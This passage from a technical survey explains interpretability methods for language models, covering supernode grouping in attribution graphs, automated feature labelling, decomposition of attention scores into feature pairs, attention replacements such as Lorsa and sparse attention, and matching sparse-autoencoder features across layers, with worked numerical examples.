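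Keeping the signs would let inputs that nearly cancel produce very large shares. If a feature receives +10 from one source and −9.9 from another, dividing by their sum gives shares of 100 and −99, which would overwhelm everything else in the matrix. Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of setting negative edges to zero before normalizing, but this removes inhibition from the calculation. The individual edges in a graph keep their signs, so a researcher can still check whether an influential feature supports or opposes the output.

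*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026) argues more broadly that ad hoc circuit pruning can sever paths, ignore inhibitory edges and keep components that fail under intervention. It proposes selecting edges with a single threshold on their marginal contribution and a statistical test to limit false positives.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph usually contains many features with nearly the same role. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. They therefore group the three into one supernode.

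One reason for this duplication is that features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew.

The edge from a supernode $S$ to a supernode $T$ is a weighted average over the members of $T$:

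$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the normalized edge from $s$ to $t$, and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside $T$. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets 60% of its input from $S$ and the rest from other groups, so its weight is 1. The other gets 20% from $S$ and 80% from the first feature, so its weight is 0.2. The edge from $S$ to $T$ is $(1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2)/1.2 \approx 0.53$. A plain average would give 0.40, because it weights both features equally even though the second gets most of its input from the first.

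The formula doesn't determine which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar edges, or have similar effects on the output, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

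Labelling features from text examples leaves a lot of room for error. For addition, the researchers could check every feature against all the two-digit problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several. They had thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Their simplified diagrams also leave out features that the model needs but they consider boring, such as one for recognizing a math problem. For this reason they don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain, and a pruned graph's completeness score doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

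### Automating labels and groups

Annotating one graph by hand takes an experienced researcher one to two hours. Labelling individual features was the first part of this work to be automated. Earlier tools prompted a language model to describe a feature from the text that most strongly activated it. This often fails for features that promote the next word, because that word comes after the token on which the feature is active. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a method for Neuronpedia that also shows the language model the tokens that follow and the outputs that the feature promotes. The new method changed one feature's label from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after its strongest activations was always "8". Lin warns that short labels based on lists of tokens may miss patterns that extend over longer text.

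Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by testing them on new text. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where it is most active. For example, on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma-2-2B appeared to detect the word "is". On the new prompts, it was also most active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

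For the Dallas prompt, this method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotator grouped 21 features into five supernodes, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. Both scores depend only on which features are included, and the automatic method included over twenty times as many, so its higher scores aren't evidence that its groups are better.

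Birardi and Paulo's interventions are a better test of the groups. Gemma outputs "Indianapolis" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed Indiana's supernodes and amplified Minnesota's, the output changed to the beginning of "Saint Paul". Across all pairs of US states, such swaps produced the intended capital 72.8% of the time. Intervening on random features from the same layers did so 0.7% of the time. Intervening on the most influential features, chosen to match the total influence of the labelled ones, did so 4.2% of the time, so influence alone is a poor way to choose which features to change.

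A pair counts as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes worked after a search for a suitable steering strength, but the controls had a similar search. The success rate varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters. When Texas was the target, automatic groups worked about as well as human ones, succeeding for 40 of 49 source states compared with 38.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by how much each input token contributed to their activation and how much they contributed to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both measures. This helps to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

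Grouping neurons with positive and negative effects separately made inhibition visible. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B predicted "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7%, while ablating a group that inhibited southern capitals raised it to 98.4%. Ablating a supernode that mixed the two kinds of neuron could have had little effect, even if both kinds mattered. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

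The simplest approach is to give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, do this with GPT-5 mini. The model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. A graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features about 60 cents.

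Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a supernode. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, and 66.6% for human groups. But GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from the same kind of description, which probably gave them an advantage. In another test, the model had to identify text that activated a supernode's features, and the scores were almost identical, at 81.7% and 81.8%.

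They also traced 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as recalling Texas before naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for this step in 97 of the graphs. In two others it missed the relevant features, and the last pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

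The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. It doesn't use the features' layers, their positions or the edges between them, so it can group two features that sound alike but do different things in the graph.

Because the method needs few resources, it can be used to search for behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and reviewed ten by hand, two of which seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", which Patel and colleagues take as a sign that the model was planning ahead. Suppressing the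 river features and checking whether "Fork" became less likely would test this more directly.

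## Edges that run through attention

An edge between features at different token positions has to run through attention, because a transcoder feature reads and writes at a single position. In each attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit sets how much a position attends to itself and to each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) circuit sets what the head copies from those positions. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, so their graphs include the information that OV circuits move between positions but not why the heads attended where they did.

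A feature can therefore matter a lot without having a strong edge. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

### Two prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first occurrence of the name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show only that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "sad" appeared earlier too, and the graph doesn't show why the attention heads copied from "Sally" instead.

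Induction heads probably explain how the model predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". Many language models contain these heads, which continue sequences that have occurred before. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there, "Sally". Earlier methods could find this mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method's failure to show it might count as a regression.

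The mechanism is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. When asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature active on the tokens that follow it, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to such questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but how they directed attention remained a conjecture.

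### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by decomposing the scores that go into the softmax. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and $x_k$ the stream at a position it could attend to (the key side). Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a head's score for this pair of positions is

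$$S = (W_Q\,x_q)^{\top}(W_K\,x_k) = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. An SAE on the residual stream writes each vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Substituting both sums and multiplying out gives

$$S = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\;d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j \;+\; \text{terms that contain a bias or an error}$$

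where $i$ runs over the features active on the query side and $j$ over those active on the key side. The terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalizes the stream first, the researcher has to apply a linearized version of that step to the feature vectors. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on the positions of the two tokens, so part of a score can come from position alone.

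An invented example with a two-dimensional stream shows the calculation. At the second "Aunt", two features are active:

- "Aunt", with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0)
- "a name comes next", with activation 1 and decoder vector (0, 1)

At "Sally", there are two features and an error, with no biases on either side:

- "previous token was Aunt", with activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 0)
- "first name", with activation 1 and decoder vector (0, 1)
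- the error vector (0, 0.5)

The head's matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pair "Aunt" and "previous token was Aunt" contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0. The other pairs work the same way:

| Query side | "previous token was Aunt" | "first name" | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| "a name comes next" | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
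| Total | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the full vectors, (2, 1) and (3, 1.5), through the matrix also gives 4.2.

A feature's row or column total is how much removing that feature lowers the score. Removing "Aunt" lowers the score by 3.3, and removing "previous token was Aunt" lowers it by 2.4. Removing both lowers it by only 2.7, because both totals include the 3.0 that the two features contribute together. The main difference from edges through frozen attention is that each contribution here requires both features, whereas with frozen attention each source adds its own term to a sum.

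Terms that include a bias are also informative. The query-side bias is the same at every position, so when it interacts with a key-side feature, the head tends to attend to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is.

### Dividing an edge among heads

Researchers need to find out which heads carried an edge to know which heads' scores to examine. This is difficult when the edge connects transcoder features several layers apart, because there are too many chains of heads between them to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing nodes at every layer, so each edge passes through at most one attention layer.

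They considered three kinds of node for this purpose: SAE features of the residual stream, SAE features of attention outputs, and multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers. They chose the residual stream features because, with the other two, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs again depend on the prompt.

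Each edge between adjacent layers is then the sum of a part through attention, a part through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part splits into one term for each head, which Kamath and colleagues call its head loading:

$$L_h = a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_t^{\top}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,d_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

Here $\alpha_h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source position. The formula uses the target's decoder vector, while transcoder edges end at an encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues regard an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring activations, since it doesn't replace any part of the model.

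Strong attention doesn't guarantee a large loading. Suppose the source's activation is 2, the target's is 3, and two heads both give the source position a weight of 0.9. If the product in brackets is 0.5 for one head and 0.02 for the other, their loadings are 2.7 and about 0.11. The second head attends to the source position as strongly as the first, but copies almost nothing from it that affects the target.

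*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) divides transcoder edges by head without adding nodes. A head's score is the difference between the full edge and the edge recomputed with that head blocked. The scores can add up to more than the full edge. The invented example in the section on computing edges had two heads and four routes, which contributed 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 to a total of 1.3. Blocking the first head leaves 0.2, so its score is 1.1. Blocking the second leaves 0.5, so its score is 0.8. The scores add up to 1.9 because the two routes that use both heads, which together contribute 0.6, are counted twice.

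### Induction and multiple choice with attention included

These tools explain the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" in the Aunt Sally graph. A small set of heads carries the edge, and their attention scores come from two kinds of interaction, one favouring names in general and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where they entered those heads' QK circuits. This left the information available for copying unchanged. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation provides because it isolates the effect on where the heads attend.

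The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough to produce the same effect.

The graph also shows how information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally". Another group of heads turns "Aunt" features into "last token was Aunt" features at the next position. Their scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. These heads therefore respond to the kind of word as well as its position. If the context contained several titled names, position would have to matter too, but Kamath and colleagues leave that for later work.

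One head can combine independent interactions. For example, when the aunt in the prompt is named Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary", Haiku supplies "Sue". Here "Mary" features interact with "token after Mary" features, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides interact with each other. The mixed pairs contribute little. A single pair of directions can't produce this pattern, so the head must be matching more than one property.

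For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the edges from option B attend to it for two reasons. Their query-side bias interacts with the "correct answer" features, so they always tend to attend to correct answers. Features that indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues report that they confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, only on the key side.

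This explains why the model attended to B, but not what activates the "correct answer" features on 1945. Those features seem to receive input from features for 1945 as the end of World War II and from features at the matching words in the question. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace the mechanism further because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

### When only the heads differ

Some edges are hard to interpret without knowing which attention heads carry them. Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features at the word "banana", mostly generic noun features and some banana features. These source features differed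 somewhat between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite answers.

The heads carrying the edges explained them. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried the edge for "yellow", and discordance heads carried it for "red". Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the opposite. The two sets then converted similar information about the noun into different signals about whether the color matched it.

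On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and injected one "red" feature, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes than the reverse, which they tentatively attribute to several concordance heads each having to confirm a different property.

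The same heads distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". Features for numbers five apart interact with the feature for 5 or 6. As in the banana example, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the given one.

### Softmax, pair counts and shared work

QK attributions explain one token's score, but its attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens. In the worked example, "Sally" has a score of 4.2. It gets 88% of the attention if the only competing token scores 2.2, but 12% if that token scores 6.2, even though the table for "Sally" is the same in both cases. A query-side feature that adds the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the weights at all.

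Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it ignored the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibition that matters, so a person has to look for it.

The number of feature pairs adds to this work. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, so each head has 2.1 million feature pairs. Sorting the terms by size helps when a few large ones dominate, but a score can also come from many small ones.

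Individual heads may also be the wrong units to analyze. Ameisen and colleagues warn of attention superposition, in which several heads jointly perform one operation and each head takes part in several operations. A single head's QK circuit would then show only part of an operation, mixed with parts of unrelated ones.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that work is spread across attention heads. They used multi-token transcoders, which encode features at the source position, move each one with a learned combination of the model's own attention patterns, and decode it at the destination. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features looked less interpretable. Work also seems to be spread across layers, since an SAE trained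 jointly on the attention values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error.

### Replacing the attention layers

If the model's heads don't correspond to individual operations, researchers can try to train units that do. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original. They found some interpretable heads, including ones that appeared to perform induction, but couldn't overcome difficulties in training the layer. Multi-token transcoders were easier to train, but they reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns form.

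They also tried to learn the QK interactions directly, with a method they call QK diagonalization. Each learned query feature interacts with only one key feature, which would avoid the quadratic number of pairs. When each query and key feature was a single direction, they struggled to match the attention patterns using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. They present all these results as preliminary.

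He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a replacement called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. At position $i$, a Lorsa head has the activation

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and writes $z_i\,w_o$ to the residual stream. Here $A_{ij}$ is its attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $w_v$ and $w_o$ are the directions it reads and writes. Only the heads with the largest activations stay active at each position. A Lorsa head thus resembles a transcoder feature that can read from earlier tokens. With its attention frozen, a feature $s$ at position $j$ contributes $a_s\,A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot d_s)$ to it.

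| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Independent Lorsa QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

The QK circuits have multiple dimensions. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave them fewer than the original heads have, so they kept the original number and let 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each circuit. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends somewhere therefore still involves many pairs of features.

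About a quarter of the learned Lorsa heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads. In Pythia, for example, the work of one Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" is split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer. In Llama, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number in the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three.

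In automated interpretability tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads beat SAE features of attention outputs in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to interpret as the SAE features, but the scores don't measure how faithful a graph built from Lorsa heads would be.

A complete replacement model combines Lorsa with transcoders, so that learned units replace both attention and MLPs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built one for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia users could generate graphs with it (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Selecting a Lorsa node shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

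This lets a graph show the reason for an attention pattern next to the edge that depends on it. It also adds a second source of reconstruction error to every layer, which is why Kamath and colleagues rejected attention replacements for their own graphs. Neither announcement gives replacement or completeness scores, which would show how much of the output these graphs trace to error nodes.

### Training attention to be sparse

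Draye and colleagues change the model instead. They add a gate to each attention connection in an existing model and continue training it. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, which softmax alone can't do. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target, and automatically adjusts the penalty on open gates.

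| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and sparse OLMo largely kept its performance on a set of benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly. The training sequences were short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so the result doesn't show that such extreme sparsity would work on long documents.

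The sparse models needed smaller circuits. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of sparse GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

To measure the effect on attribution graphs, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with replacement scores above 0.80 on both versions of GPT-2 and analysed ten pruned graphs. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge in the sparse model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of key and query positions within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads. Because closed connections contribute nothing, computing each graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

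For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. All five copied directly from "large" to the last token. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' findings on a similar French prompt. However, the "opposite" features acted mainly on the key side in sparse GPT-2, along with "large" features, but on the query side in Haiku. Suppressing them on the query side in Haiku made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of its opposite.

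The difference could come from the models, the prompts or the retraining. A sparse model may reach nearly the same loss as the original by a different mechanism, so its graph is direct evidence only about the retrained model. Comparing interventions on matching features in both versions would test whether the explanation also holds for the original. For now, the evidence on attribution graphs comes only from GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B took too much computation.

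## How features persist, strengthen and change from layer to layer

Many edges in a traced graph connect features that mean nearly the same thing at successive layers. Some of them show the model keeping information it already has, and others show it computing something new. To tell them apart, one can split the preactivation of an SAE feature $t$ after a layer into a part from the old stream, $e_t \cdot x_{\text{before}}$, and a part from the layer's update, $e_t \cdot (\text{attn} + \text{mlp})$. The invented numbers below assume a threshold of 3 and no bias:

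| What happens to the feature | From the old stream | From the update | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried unchanged | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Strengthened | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Combined from two sources | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Suppressed | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Newly created | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the combined case, neither part reaches the threshold alone. Two features that were both in the old stream can also combine this way.

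The first two rows assume that the feature already existed before the layer. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 7 doesn't correspond to feature 500 at layer 8. To follow a feature from one layer to the next, they first have to find its counterpart by comparing either when features are active or which directions they write to.

### Matching features by when they are active

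Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared all pairs of residual-stream features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. With 24,576 features at each of 12 layers, that makes more than 6 billion pairs. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and computed four measures:

- Pearson correlation between the two activations.
- Jaccard similarity: the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
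- Sufficiency: how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity: how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose that threshold by judging whether the labels of sample pairs matched in meaning. One feature for panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step.

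Yet more than half the features at each layer had no such counterpart, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers build up features for later use and that the model then drops them. But information stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it, so a layer would have to erase a lot for most features to vanish in one step. It seems more likely that neighbouring dictionaries often divide similar information differently.

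Some features have narrower counterparts in later layers. A layer-2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature responds only to evidence in court. A broad feature and a narrow one can't reach a correlation of 0.95, even if the narrow one depends entirely on the broad one.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the missing features were still in the residual stream but absent from the next dictionary. In that case, the next dictionary's reconstruction error should contain their decoder directions. They found no sign of this and suggest the features may have split or merged.

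To find combinations, Balcells and colleagues looked for later features with near-certain links to two features in the layer before. Whenever a layer-2 feature for Estonia was active, two layer-1 features were almost always active too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. They compare this to an AND gate. They compare another case to an OR gate, in which a layer-1 feature for "Life" was almost always active when either of two layer-0 features for names containing "Life" was active.

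Each of these measures establishes only one of the two conditions for its gate. An AND gate also requires the Estonia feature to be active whenever both earlier features are, which high necessity doesn't show. An OR gate also requires the "Life" feature to be inactive whenever both of its inputs are, which high sufficiency doesn't show.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether these links were causal by setting the earlier feature to zero in a sample of pairs and recording the change in the later one. On average, the effect was larger for more similar pairs on all four measures of similarity, but the relationship was weak. The test also misses redundant causes because it removes only one feature at a time.

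Correlation is still useful for checking labels. An automatic label described one feature as responding to padding or cushioning, but its close match in the next layer had an apparently unrelated label. When the researchers looked at the text, they found the first feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

### Matching features by the directions they write to

Researchers can compare decoder vectors without running any text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the one-to-one matching between two layers that minimizes the total squared distance between partners:

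$$\min_{P} \sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{A} - d_{P(i)}^{B} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $P$ matches each feature $i$ at layer $A$ to a distinct feature at layer $B$. The full method also compares encoder vectors and biases, but comparing decoder vectors alone worked about as well.

Features at different depths add vectors of different scales, but their decoder vectors have similar lengths, which makes the features harder to match. Balagansky and colleagues correct for this with folding, which multiplies each decoder vector by the feature's JumpReLU threshold and divides the encoder vector and bias by it. For example, a feature with threshold 2, activation 6 and a decoder vector of length 1 would then have threshold 1, activation 3 and a decoder vector of length 2. It still adds a vector of length 6, but the decoder's length now reflects the feature's usual scale. Folding improved the matches.

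On Gemma 2, matched features kept similar meanings for about five layers, according to a language model that compared their labels. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning by this measure. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, whose average number of active features per token jumps between 59 and 141 in the first five layers but stays between 68 and 83 in nearly all later ones. When they chose early dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's stream better, so at least some of the apparent change in the early layers came from the choice of dictionaries.

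One-to-one matching also pairs every feature with another, even if the feature is new or has no successor. A large distance between two matched features can indicate a forced match, but the method can't represent one feature splitting into two.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement and also looked for a feature's origin inside the layer. They take a residual-stream feature after the layer and find the decoder vector most similar to its own in each of three dictionaries: one for the previous residual stream, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The three best scores suggest where the feature came from:

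| Previous stream | Attention or MLP | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The stream carried it over |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created it |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

"Processed" covers two different cases. If the MLP feature points the same way as the old feature, the MLP is probably strengthening the old feature. If the new feature's direction lies between those of the old feature and the MLP feature, the MLP has probably added something to the old feature.

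Laptev and colleagues repeat this match layer by layer to build what they call a flow graph. One graph traces a particle physics feature from layer 24 back to the start of the model. Its ancestor at layer 17 is about gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. That ancestor has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the previous particle physics feature and 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories, so the MLP may have added theoretical content to an existing topic.

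At layer 7, the corresponding scores are 0.30 and 0.82. Laptev and colleagues again call the feature processed, although one could reasonably consider 0.30 low and call it new. In cases like this, the classification depends on the cutoffs, which differ between layers.

Long chains of matches are harder to trust. Earlier researchers had found that strengthening a feature for London in Gemma produced text about fashion. Laptev and colleagues traced this feature back to fashion-related features in the early layers, which they take as an explanation. They could be right, but a series of approximate matches could also lead from one topic to another.

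They then ran text through the model and recorded which of a feature's matches were active along with it. After layer 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, features whose only active match was an MLP feature became rarer, and features whose only active match was in the previous stream became more common. This suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. Overall, the largest group was features with no active match.

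To test for causation, Laptev and colleagues removed matched predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the target feature switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so cosine similarity gives some information about causation. When a feature had active predecessors in both the stream and a module, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. In many cases, the target was about as likely to stay active as to switch off after every matched predecessor was removed, so the matching had missed other causes.

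### When two features combine into a third

Combinations are one kind of cause that similarity can miss. Suppose a ReLU feature $t$ has encoder vector $(1, 1, 0)$ and bias −3. An earlier feature $s$ contributes $(2, 0, 0)$ to the stream, an MLP feature $u$ adds $(0, 2, 0)$, and other features supply $(0, 0, 2)$. The preactivation of $t$ is

$$2 + 2 - 3 = 1$$

so $t$ is active. Removing either $s$ or $u$ lowers the preactivation to −1 and switches it off. But if the decoder vector of $t$ points along $(1, 1, 1)$, its cosine with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. A search for cosines above 0.7 would miss both causes. It would succeed if $u$ alone wrote along $(1, 1, 1)$, because the MLP would then be writing the target feature directly.

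Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how often this happens. They searched for triples made up of a state feature $s$ in the stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in the MLP's output and a target feature $t$ in the stream after the layer. The study had three stages:

1. Run 20 million tokens through the model and collect triples of features that occur together, favouring those where the MLP changes the target's activation.
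2. Score each triple by how much more active $t$ is when $s$ and $u$ occur together than their separate averages would predict.
3. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active, remove what $u$ writes, encode the altered stream again and measure the change in $t$.

The score in the second stage is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[a_t]}{\text{std}(a_t)}$$

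Suppose $t$ averages 5 when both $s$ and $u$ are active, 1 when $s$ is active, 1 when $u$ is active and 0.1 overall. The numerator is then $5 - 1 - 1 + 0.1 = 3.1$. It would be zero if the averages simply added up.

In the third stage, Droste and colleagues call an effect strong if the average activation of $t$ rises or falls by at least two of its standard deviations.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
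|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
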